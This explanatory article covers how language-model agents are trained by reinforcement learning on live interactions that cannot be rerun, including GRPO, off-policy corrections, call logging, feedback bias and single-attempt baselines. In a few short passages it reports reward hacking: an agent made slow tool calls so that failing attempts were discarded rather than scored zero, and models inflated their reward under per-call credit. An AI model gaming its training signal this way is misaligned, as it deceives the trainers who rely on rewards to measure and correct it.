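# Training language-model agents on live interactions that cannot be rerun

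## How agents are trained, and what changes with real users

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, calling tools such as a database search or a payment system and using the results to choose what to do next. Coding assistants and customer-service bots are examples. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and controls when it is called again.

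Agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of this practice takes place in simulations, which developers can restart. Some companies now also train on live traffic, the interactions between a deployed agent and real users or real systems. Developers cannot restart these interactions, and training on them produces a slightly different model from the one that took part in them.

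### A refund request as a training example

An online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, asks whether the money should go back to the card, calls the refund tool and confirms the payment. The full record of this attempt, including the prompts, model outputs, tool results and customer messages, is called a trajectory or "rollout".

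Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model, viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities, is called a policy. After the agent looks up an order, the policy might give a 70% probability to text that begins a refund, 20% to a request for a photo and 10% to a refusal. The serving software then picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same ticket can go differently on another try.

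The reward is the number the grader gives, here 1 for the correct refund and 0 for anything else. A reward of 1 is more informative when most attempts at the ticket fail than when they all succeed. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, the reward they would expect in that situation, and call the difference the advantage. If the agent succeeds one time in four on average, the baseline is 0.25, so a success has an advantage of +0.75 and a failure has an advantage of −0.25.

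*τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for such agents, includes a simulated shop of this kind. The shop has an orders database, tools for changing it, a written returns policy and a second language model that plays the customer. In one task, the agent succeeds only if it records the correct return, changes nothing else in the database and includes the right amounts in its messages.

### The policy gradient

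Most methods for training agents estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that average reward rises. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The weights are $\theta$, the average reward is $J(\theta)$, and a trajectory is $\tau$. At each step $t$, the model's full prompt is $s_t$ and its output is $a_t$. The policy gives that output probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and its advantage is $A_t$. The gradient of the logarithm points towards weights that make the output more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage makes outputs that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely. The sum runs over the steps of one trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over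 many trajectories.

The expression inside the brackets has no term for the customer's behavior because that term drops out in the derivation. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probability that this ticket arrives, the policy's probability for each output, and the world's probability for each response, such as a tool result or an angry reply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient. Training therefore requires no model of how customers behave, but it does require samples of what they actually did, because the average is still over complete trajectories.

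The subscript $\tau\sim p_\theta$ means that those samples have to come from the current policy, with each trajectory occurring as often as that policy would produce it. Suppose an old version of the agent issued refunds without checking the order in half of its attempts, and the current version does so in a tenth. An average over the old records gives that habit five times its proper weight, and it leaves out anything the current version does that the old one never did. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy, but it leaves the average unchanged only when the outputs come from the current policy, because otherwise the extra terms don't cancel out.

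### Four attempts at one ticket

The formula leaves open where the baseline comes from. One option is to train a second model, a critic, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for language models, makes do without one. It runs the same prompt several times and scores each attempt against the others:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

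where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ the number of attempts in the group.

Suppose the agent tries the kettle ticket four times. In the first attempt it refunds $40 and gets a reward of 1. In the second it refuses, wrongly claiming that the return period is over. In the third it refunds the whole order, including items that arrived intact. In the fourth it keeps asking for an order number until the customer gives up. The last three attempts each get a reward of 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$, so the first attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The third attempt's correct order lookup therefore becomes less likely along with its excessive refund, and training can separate the two only by comparing attempts over many tickets.

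With two successes out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025 because it favours prompts on which nearly all attempts score alike. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This always happens with a group of one, because the mean is the single attempt's own reward.

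Critic-free methods of this kind are dominant because the usual training environment is easy to reset. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls this environment "fully resettable" and points out that a trainer can sample many answers to any prompt without expensive interaction with the outside world. The trainer can therefore use extra computation in place of a critic, which is often as large as the model itself. This works for mathematics problems but not for live conversations with customers, which cannot be rerun.

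### From question answering to deployment

In *Learning on the job*, a talk for engineers, Raymond Feng (2026) described four training settings. Each is more realistic than the last and gives the trainer less control. Feng works at Applied Compute, which trains custom models for businesses.

The simplest setting is question answering. A program that Feng calls the orchestrator holds a question and its correct answer, sends the question to the model and passes the reply to a grader. The training software computes new weights from a batch of graded replies and copies them to the servers that run the model. Then the next round begins. The training team controls every part of this loop, including the format of the text.

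Synthetic environments add tools and a changing state. The orchestrator now alternates between the model and a sandbox (an isolated copy of a file system or a shop database) until the task ends. The sandbox lies outside the training software, but the team can still reset any task to its starting state and make the repeated attempts that GRPO needs, either one at a time or in parallel.

Agents also learn from faults in the sandbox. In one of Applied Compute's training runs, a network fault made about 10% of tool calls fail, and the model's responses kept getting shorter although the reward did not penalize length. Feng's explanation is that each additional step was another chance to hit a failure and score zero. In another run, the team discarded attempts that exceeded a time limit. On hard problems, the model began making slow tool calls in quick succession, which pushed the attempt past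 the limit, so it was discarded instead of scored zero.

An obvious remedy is to train inside the customer's system instead of imitating it. In this third setting, the business keeps its own harness, and the trainer controls only the point where the harness calls the model and records what goes in and out. NVIDIA's Polar framework, which Feng cites, records these calls without access to the harness's logic. The data therefore come in whatever form the harness produces. Interactions can still be replayed if the harness runs on test data that its owner can restore, but not if the agent is interacting with a real person.

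The last setting is a single agent that serves many users on many tasks, judges its own performance and updates its weights from each interaction. Feng presented this as a vision of where the field is going and called learning from such interactions an open research problem.

### Data that cannot be repeated and data that are out of date

Feng names two difficulties with real-world data: nobody can replay the data, and they are often off-policy. These are separate problems that damage different parts of the policy gradient. Feng describes them as the same issue because the trainer has lost control of how the data are produced, and they do share that cause.

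Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, call training on-policy when the model that produced the responses is identical to the model that learns from them, and off-policy when the two differ. The model that produced the data is the behaviour policy. Whether data are on-policy is thus a question about their author, and whether they are replayable is a question about the situation in which they arose. All four combinations occur:

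| | From the current model | From an older or different model |
|---|---|---|
| Replayable | A sandbox ticket, attempted just now | The same sandbox ticket, attempted three updates ago |
| Not replayable | A real customer's ticket, answered just now | A real customer's ticket from last month |

When the current agent handles a ticket for a real customer, the data is on-policy, so the average in the formula is valid. But the record contains only one reply and one reaction, and nobody can find out how the same customer would have reacted to a different reply, so GRPO has no group from which to compute an advantage. Old sandbox attempts do provide a group, perhaps four per ticket, so GRPO can compute a mean and standard deviation, but they are off-policy because the model has changed since it produced them.

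Suppose a team trains an agent on Monday's customer tickets and installs the new weights overnight. In a sandbox, Tuesday's model could attempt Monday's tickets again, so collecting fresh data on the same tasks would take only computing time. With real customers, Monday's conversations can't be repeated. Tuesday's conversations will be on-policy, but they will concern other orders and complaints. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that getting fresh samples from an updated version of their code-completion model requires putting that version in front of users. Each live interaction therefore becomes permanently stale once the model is updated, and a trainer who wants to keep using the old record has to correct for its origin. The usual correction is an importance weight, the ratio of the current model's probability for the recorded output to the behaviour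 policy's.

Some tasks can be rerun only in part. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies office assistants that edit files and write reports. The assistant can repeat a task later from a saved copy of the workspace, but the user has judged one result and moved on, so later attempts receive no verdict from that user. For the kettle ticket, a shop could likewise restore the order database, but the customer would not be there to respond to another attempt.

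### Where off-policy data come from

The most obvious source of off-policy data is policy lag, which occurs when the model has been updated one or more times since it produced the data. It happens even in sandboxes, because teams accept it to train faster. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways it arises. A team may split a large batch of attempts into small portions and update the weights after each, so the later portions come from a model several steps old. Or generation and training may run at the same time, so new weights can arrive while the model is halfway through an answer, and one trajectory then contains output from several versions of the model. Definitions of "on-policy" vary, and Yang and colleagues still apply the term to the reuse of one batch because the policy changes little within it.

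Training–inference mismatch can occur even without a weight update. Developers serve a model with software built for fast generation and train it with different software, and the two can compute slightly different token probabilities from identical weights. Zheng and colleagues trace this to different low-level numerical routines; even the serving software alone may give varying results for the same input. The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a small numerical difference can change which ones are used. Strictly speaking, even data from a minute ago may therefore be slightly off-policy, so Zheng and colleagues exclude this discrepancy from their definition.

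*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives a reason to treat the numerical mismatch and lag as separate problems. It cites a result by Marek and Ryabinin from the same year that corrections that work against lag, such as limiting how far one update can change the policy, fail against the mismatch. Training systems that generate and learn at the same time have to deal with both.

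The remaining source is another model's logs. A shop that has run its support desk on one vendor's model for two years may now want to train its own smaller model on the transcripts. Researchers also use other models' output deliberately, and several methods in Yang and colleagues' survey mix demonstrations from a stronger model with the learner's own attempts. The behaviour policy behind this data was never an earlier version of the learner, and the two may differ in almost every sentence they write.

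### Why companies want live data anyway

The main attraction of training on live interactions is that they involve real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train a coding agent at the software company Cursor, observe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on *τ-bench*. Using the same agent and the same 165 airline and retail tasks, they had 451 people play the customer and compared the results with those of 31 language models in that role. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. Agents succeeded more often with the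 models than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks the final state of the database, was only weakly related to how people rated the service.

The participants were paid volunteers playing a written role, so the study does not show how customers behave when their own money is at stake. Better models may also make better simulators, though general ability did not reliably predict realism among the 31 models. Even so, an agent that practises only on patient, well-organised customers gets little practice with impatient or disorganised ones.

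Live traffic also provides real outcomes in large numbers. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained the model behind Fin, its customer-service agent, by reinforcement learning on whether customers' problems were resolved, using years of the product's own data. Fin's website describes the training data as de-identified and drawn from past interactions. Fin was then resolving two million queries a week. At that rate, a problem that affects one query in 100,000 comes up about twenty times a week, even if no one would have thought to include it in a simulation.

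## What a log of real use records and leaves out

A shop's help desk keeps transcripts of who wrote what and when. Training an agent also requires the exact prompt the model received and the exact tokens it produced, because the policy gradient depends on them. Recent systems can record both, but no system can record how a customer would have reacted to a reply the agent never sent.

### From a model call to a training example

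To record an agent's model calls, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, change the address to which the harness sends them, so that the calls go through a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model. The proxy handles each call in four steps:

1. It detects which company's request format the harness uses.
2. It translates the request into a common format and asks for token probabilities.
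3. It forwards the request to the model and stores the prompt tokens, the output tokens and their probabilities.
4. It translates the response back into the format the harness expects.

The proxy might record four calls for the kettle ticket. The first prompt contains the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint, and the model responds with an order lookup. The second prompt contains all of that plus the order details, and the model asks whether the money should go back to the card. The third adds the customer's answer, and the model issues the refund. The fourth adds the payment system's response, and the model writes a closing message. Each prompt repeats the earlier ones, so a trainer who treated the calls as separate examples would process the shop's instructions four times.

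Polar can merge such calls into one trajectory if a new prompt begins with the whole of an earlier prompt. It adds a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model produced, so that training adjusts the probabilities of only those tokens and not of the customer's messages or the order details. Over the same three training steps, merging reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. When Xu and colleagues instead gave every separate call the reward for the whole session, they saw significant reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

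In many sessions the calls branch, because a harness may retry a malformed tool call, give part of the task to a subagent (another run of a model with its own prompt), or replace a long history with a summary. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore arranges the calls in a tree, attaching each one to the earlier call whose history matches the longest part of its prompt. It discards abandoned retries and drops an entire attempt if it has too many branches. It also excludes subagents and summary-writing, because the final reward is a poor measure of the model's performance on either. As a result, the model gets no direct training in writing summaries, although its later steps depend on them.

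Both systems improved agents while leaving the harness unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 293 programming tasks and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests:

| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |

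The paper attributes the large gain with Codex to its unfamiliar tool formats. Much of that gain probably came from learning to operate the harness, since the same model could already solve about a third of the bugs with the other harnesses.

Song and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30A3B, on general computer tasks such as office work and data analysis. Training raised its score on their benchmark from 52.64 to 62.62 with OpenClaw, a personal-assistant harness, and from 37.06 to 51.87 with Claude Code. They also trained the model in a simpler agent loop of their own. The model trained this way scored 59.90 in that loop but only 50.33 in OpenClaw, which supports training an agent in the harness it will use.

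All these experiments used sandboxes, so Xu and colleagues could run each task 16 times, and Song and colleagues could run each task eight times when they used GRPO.

### What to store

A trainer who wants to correct later for the age or origin of the data has to store the necessary information when the model responds. Two reports on training agents describe much of this information. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) covers tokens, probabilities, model versions and identifiers for each part of a session. *T1* (2026) adds the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model used for each token.

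| Field | Why a trainer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact token identifiers for prompts and outputs | The same text can correspond to several token sequences with different probabilities |
| Probability of each output token | It is the denominator of the importance weight |
| Sampling settings | They change the probabilities from which the serving software picks |
| Model version | It identifies the behaviour policy and shows how many updates have happened since |
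| Tool results, as the model received them | They are part of the prompt for the next output |
| Session and turn identifiers | They connect the calls to each other and to outcomes that arrive later |
| Sub-networks used, in a mixture-of-experts model | The training software can use the same ones when it recomputes probabilities |

Sampling settings are easy to overlook. Temperature, for example, controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens before the software picks one. Suppose a single token decides between the earlier options, with probabilities of 70% for a refund, 20% for a photo request and 10% for a refusal. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 91%, 7% and 2%. A trainer who knew the model version but not the temperature would calculate the probability of a refusal as 10% instead of about 2%, and the resulting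 importance weight would be more than five times too small.

Even with the right settings, probabilities recomputed from saved weights don't quite match the originals, because serving and training software differ numerically. Song and colleagues therefore record the probabilities during generation. Asynchronous training systems sometimes lose these values, and old transcripts from another company's model may never have included them. A complete record also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so consent and privacy limit what a company can keep.

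### When the recorded text is not what the model saw

A log that stores text instead of tokens doesn't record which tokens the model chose, because a model's vocabulary often allows several ways to divide a word. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces "having" as "h" and "aving". The harness receives the word as text and includes it in the next prompt, where the software may divide it into "hav" and "ing". Training on that prompt would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose.

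Model interfaces used to return only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* introduced an option for vLLM, a program that serves models, to return the exact token identifiers as well. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded" for training software.

It is less clear how much this matters. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) converted the outputs of four models to text and back. This changed up to 5.2% of the outputs, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. They then deliberately split tokens to test how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 moved a single update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different data.

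Dong and Qin did full training runs on school mathematics problems with 18 pairs of models. In each pair, one model's data kept the original tokens, and the other's had a tenth of its tokens split. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the effect on accuracy could be zero. Token differences are far rarer in ordinary use than in this experiment. However, *AT²PO* (2026) traces instability in the training of a search agent mainly to such differences and keeps the original tokens to prevent it.

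Software can also change the model's text before putting it into the next prompt. A standard template for formatting conversations can remove a marker that the model produced around its earlier reasoning, as He and colleagues found. Tool software may also repair an invalid command. If the kettle agent omits a bracket from its refund command and the software adds it, training on the later prompt would reward the agent for a correct command that it didn't write. Reformatting a tool call changed the text in all nine test cases that Dong and Qin constructed.

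Some frameworks put the original tokens back into the later prompt, which lets them merge more calls. He and colleagues object that this changes the prompt for the next output. If the model saw "hav" and "ing" when it chose its next words, a trainer that restores "h" and "aving" calculates the probability of those words given a prompt the model never received. He and colleagues merge calls only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new training example.

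Summaries cause larger gaps. Suppose the conversation about the kettle grows long, and the harness replaces its first thirty messages with a summary that omits the order number. The agent asks for the number again, and the annoyed customer leaves. The question looks careless in the full transcript, but it was reasonable given the summary. A trainer who uses the full transcript would discourage the agent from asking when the number is already in its context, which it never did, and nothing would show that the summary was the cause.

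These breaks are common. In He and colleagues' training runs for a coding agent, only 36% of attempts stayed whole as a single training example, and the average attempt was split into 2.4 examples. Splitting attempts can distort GRPO's baseline. Suppose one attempt succeeds and another fails, but summaries split the successful one into three examples. The baseline is 0.5 when averaged over attempts and 0.75 when averaged over examples. The higher baseline gives the success less credit and the failure a larger penalty. He and colleagues recommend averaging over attempts.

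*Occamy-1.0* excludes sessions from training if they contain changes that its software can't explain, but keeps them for inspection. This keeps wrong tokens out of the training data, although agents can learn to exploit a rule that drops failures.

### The reply the customer never received

Even a perfect record of the kettle ticket shows only how the customer reacted to a refund, not how they would have reacted to a request for a photo.

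Online advertisers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. A search engine's log records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) treats this as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who pulls one lever does not learn what the others would have paid.

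In their setup, each situation $x$ comes with a reward for every possible action, but the system sees only the reward $r_a$ for the action $a$ that it takes. The log therefore consists of triples $(x,a,r_a)$. The aim is to use them to find a rule $h$, which picks an action for each situation, with a high average reward:

$$V^h=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{h(x)}\right]$$

For the shop, $x$ is the ticket, $a$ is the reply and $r_a$ is 1 if the reply solved the problem. Whenever $h$ would choose a different reply from the logged one, the log doesn't contain the reward used in the formula.

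A model trained to predict the missing rewards can fail when the log contains far more of one action than another. Strehl and colleagues give the example of a log in which one action occurs a million times and another only a hundred times. In the shop's case, these could be refunds and photo requests. A model that minimizes its average error will mainly fit the refunds and may be badly wrong about photo requests. If it overestimates their reward, a rule that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will start requesting photos everywhere.

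One method estimates from the log how often the old system chose each action, then gives more weight to the actions it rarely chose. Because the weight has an upper limit, the method undervalues very rare actions and may miss a good policy that depends on them. The log contains no evidence about actions the old system never took.

The old system does not have to choose at random. If it always showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, Strehl and colleagues can treat the log as if the system had chosen between them at random, provided that the visitors and their interests were similar on both days. Successive versions of a support agent could be compared in the same way if they faced similar tickets, but a version released just before Christmas will face different tickets from one released in January.

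Language models have one advantage here, because they normally pick tokens at random and the proxy can record the probabilities. But an agent may never write the same paragraph twice, whereas a search engine may show the same advertisement thousands of times. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) reduces the number of options by keeping the language model fixed and learning which prompt to give it for each user.

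Conversations add another difficulty because each reply affects what the customer writes next. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes reinforcement learning as a sequence of contextual bandits in which earlier actions help determine later situations. If the kettle agent had asked for a photo, the rest of the recorded conversation might not have happened. Methods that learn from single attempts have to estimate the reward that untried alternatives would have received.

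### Hard tickets, silent customers and late complaints

Recorded rewards can also be misleading about the replies that customers did receive. Suppose the shop has a large model and a small one, and sends most of its hard tickets to the large one:

| | Easy tickets solved | Hard tickets solved | All tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
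| Small model | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The large model does better on both kinds of ticket but looks much worse overall. Statisticians call ticket difficulty a confounder, because it affects both the choice of model and the result. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two treatments for kidney stones. The less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet open surgery did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had used the less invasive treatment more often on small stones, which are easier to treat.

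The shop can compare tickets of equal difficulty if it has recorded the difficulty, but it may not know that a customer has already phoned twice. Bottou and colleagues recommend random assignment, which makes the groups comparable even on unrecorded factors, but such experiments can take months.

Difficulty also affects training on a single agent's data. If the shop uses a baseline of 0.6 for every ticket, a careful reply to a nearly hopeless ticket usually gets an advantage of −0.6, while a poor reply to an easy one may get +0.4. With on-policy data, this only adds noise, which averages out over many tickets. But it causes a lasting bias if a trainer mixes data from several models and an unrecorded factor influenced which model received which ticket.

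Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine replay with random assignment. They run each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written, and use a small randomized experiment to learn how users judge such outputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these two sources are enough to estimate how well each model would perform. A large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise but cannot replace the experiment. The proof covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's mood affects their messages and therefore the model's later outputs, which breaks one of the assumptions.

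Most customers also leave no rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that companies often get explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it. They cite their earlier publication on a deployed system, where ratings suggested a quality of 34% but the corrected estimate was 83%. A tenfold difference in response rates can produce such a gap. Suppose 830 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop receives about 8 positive ratings and 17 negative ones, so about a third are positive.

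Morandi and Viswanathan tested a statistical correction on simulated feedback, where they knew the true quality. The plain average of the feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it approximate information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that information, similar methods were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

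This correction estimates the quality of the whole system, not the missing reward for an individual conversation. A customer who got a refund and one who gave up after the agent kept asking for an order number may both close the window without leaving feedback. Counting missing feedback as success would reward the agent for making customers give up, while ignoring conversations without feedback would skew the training data toward angry customers.

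Some results appear only after the conversation ends. The customer may thank the agent for the refund on Monday and complain two weeks later that the money went to an expired card. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) proposes that useful records should connect a decision to the situation in which the agent made it and to its later effects. The shop would therefore link the complaint to the original session and change that session's reward from 1 to 0. If the shop updates its agent every night, the corrected example comes from a version of the agent that is fourteen updates old.

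## Learning when no second attempt is possible

GRPO computes an attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same task. A real customer's support ticket allows only one attempt, so the reward equals the mean, the advantage is always zero, and the attempt provides no training signal. Developers can instead compare the reward with a baseline drawn from other customers' tickets or from a model that predicts rewards. They can also simulate the situation, including the customer, and rerun the ticket there.

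### Borrowing a baseline from other tickets

The simplest substitute is the average reward over recent tickets. Suppose half of the shop's tickets are easy and half are hard, and the agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The overall average reward is then 0.55.

| | Advantage against the overall mean | Advantage against the mean for that difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ticket, solved | +0.45 | +0.10 |
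| Easy ticket, failed | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| Hard ticket, solved | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| Hard ticket, failed | −0.55 | −0.20 |

The overall mean is wrong for both kinds of ticket, but its errors cancel out on average if the current model wrote the replies. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the reply,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]=b\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

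The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so the baseline's contributions to the different replies sum to zero, and the baseline affects only the noise. In the example, the average squared advantage is 0.2475 with the overall mean and 0.125 with separate means, so the shop would need roughly twice as many tickets with the overall mean to get an equally precise estimate.

The cancellation fails when the data come from another model. Suppose the agent can either investigate a hard ticket or refuse it. Investigating solves 22.5% of hard tickets and refusing solves 10%, so training should favour investigation. The current model chooses each option half the time. The log comes from an older version that investigated 80 hard tickets, solving 18, and refused 20, solving 2.

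The table shows the total advantage of each kind of reply over 100 hard tickets. The current model is equally likely to give either kind, so training makes the one with the higher total more likely.

| Who wrote the replies | Baseline | Total for investigating | Total for refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.55 | −16.25 | −22.50 | +6.25 |
| Current model | 0.20 | +1.25 | −5.00 | +6.25 |
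| Older model | 0.55 | −26.00 | −9.00 | −17.00 |
| Older model | 0.20 | +2.00 | −2.00 | +4.00 |

The choice of baseline makes no difference when training on the current model's replies, but with the older model's replies, using the overall mean as the baseline reverses the direction of learning. Most replies to hard tickets earn less than that mean, 0.55, so training discourages what the older model did most often, which was the better option. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, in general, raising the baseline by some amount reduces the credit for every success and increases the penalty for every failure by that amount.

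A baseline of 0.20 gives the right direction here, but a well-chosen baseline is not enough in general. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that many uncorrected updates would move a model away from even the best possible policy. Within the class of updates the paper studies, the two ways to avoid this are to apply importance weights to whole trajectories, or to penalize the model for departing from a reference model and choose a baseline that matches the penalty. The proof assumes that the model's output determines what happens next, so it does not cover customers' unpredictable replies.

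### Keeping a running estimate for each prompt

A separate baseline for each prompt removes the noise that comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a tally of successes $\alpha$ and failures $\beta$ for every training prompt. After each attempt, they shrink the old tally and add the new reward $r$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\,\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\,\beta+(1-r),\qquad \hat v=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

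The factor $\rho$ lies between 0.875 and 0.96 in Xu and Ding's experiments. It is smaller when the model has changed more since its last attempt at the prompt, so outdated results lose weight faster. The advantage is $r-\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the value before the update, so that the baseline does not depend on the reply being scored. Xu and Ding then rescale the advantages across the whole batch.

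For example, a prompt with a tally of 2 successes and 6 failures has an estimated success rate of 0.25. If the next attempt succeeds, its advantage is +0.75 before rescaling. With $\rho=0.875$, the tally becomes 2.75 successes and 5.25 failures, and the estimate rises to 0.34.

Xu and Ding compared this method with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a Python tool. GRPO made eight attempts at each of 256 problems per batch, and the new method made one attempt at each of 2,048. Under GRPO, between 60% and just over 80% of attempts were in groups where all eight received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. On five sets of competition problems, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with the new method and 60.4% with GRPO. The accuracy of individual answers differed little, at 56.0% with the new method and 55.7%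 with GRPO. The second comparison is more relevant to customer service, because a customer receives one answer.

The method makes one attempt per batch, but it assumes that prompts recur, and a shop rarely receives the same ticket twice. The shop could keep a tally for each category, such as damaged kitchen goods, but every category would again mix easy and hard tickets. The method also starts with eight attempts at every prompt. Without these, training was unstable at first and ended with lower accuracy.

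### Predicting the reward with a second model

A value model, or critic, uses the text so far to estimate the expected reward. It can supply a baseline for a new ticket if it has learned from similar ones. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic in a method called SAO, which makes a single attempt at each prompt. The developer Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

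A value model can also assign different credit to different parts of an attempt. SAO does this with an established technique called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the change in that prediction plus any reward received. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the later changes count towards earlier steps.

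Suppose that in the attempt where the agent correctly looked up the kettle order but then refunded every item, the value model predicts 0.4 before the lookup, 0.6 before the refund and 0.1 before the closing message, and the final reward is 0. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the lookup gets an advantage of +0.2, the refund −0.5 and the closing message −0.1. GRPO would have penalized all three equally. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are −0.4, −0.6 and −0.1, so the lookup is penalized for the later refund.

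A low $\lambda$ thus assigns credit more precisely but relies on the value model's predictions, which bias learning if they are wrong, even when the data are on-policy. With $\lambda=1$, the value model is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. Hou and colleagues set $\lambda$ just below 1 for long outputs. They calculate an advantage for each token and skip tool results, linking the last token of one action to the first token of the next.

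The value model learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It has to keep up with a changing agent, so Hou and colleagues update it twice for each agent update. They also freeze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because training them made learning unstable.

SAO was tested on mathematics problems, using a 30-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool. The problems included AIME 2025, a school competition, and BeyondAIME, a harder set in the same style.

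| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| Mean of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per prompt | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO, one attempt per prompt | 97.3% | 74.8% |

SAO and this version of GRPO used the same rule to exclude tokens whose probability had changed too much. SAO solved 29.8% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and GRPO solved 27.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting model. Training with the per-prompt mean barely improved on the starting model, but this mean was a plain moving average, without the initial attempts and adjustable memory of Xu and Ding's method.

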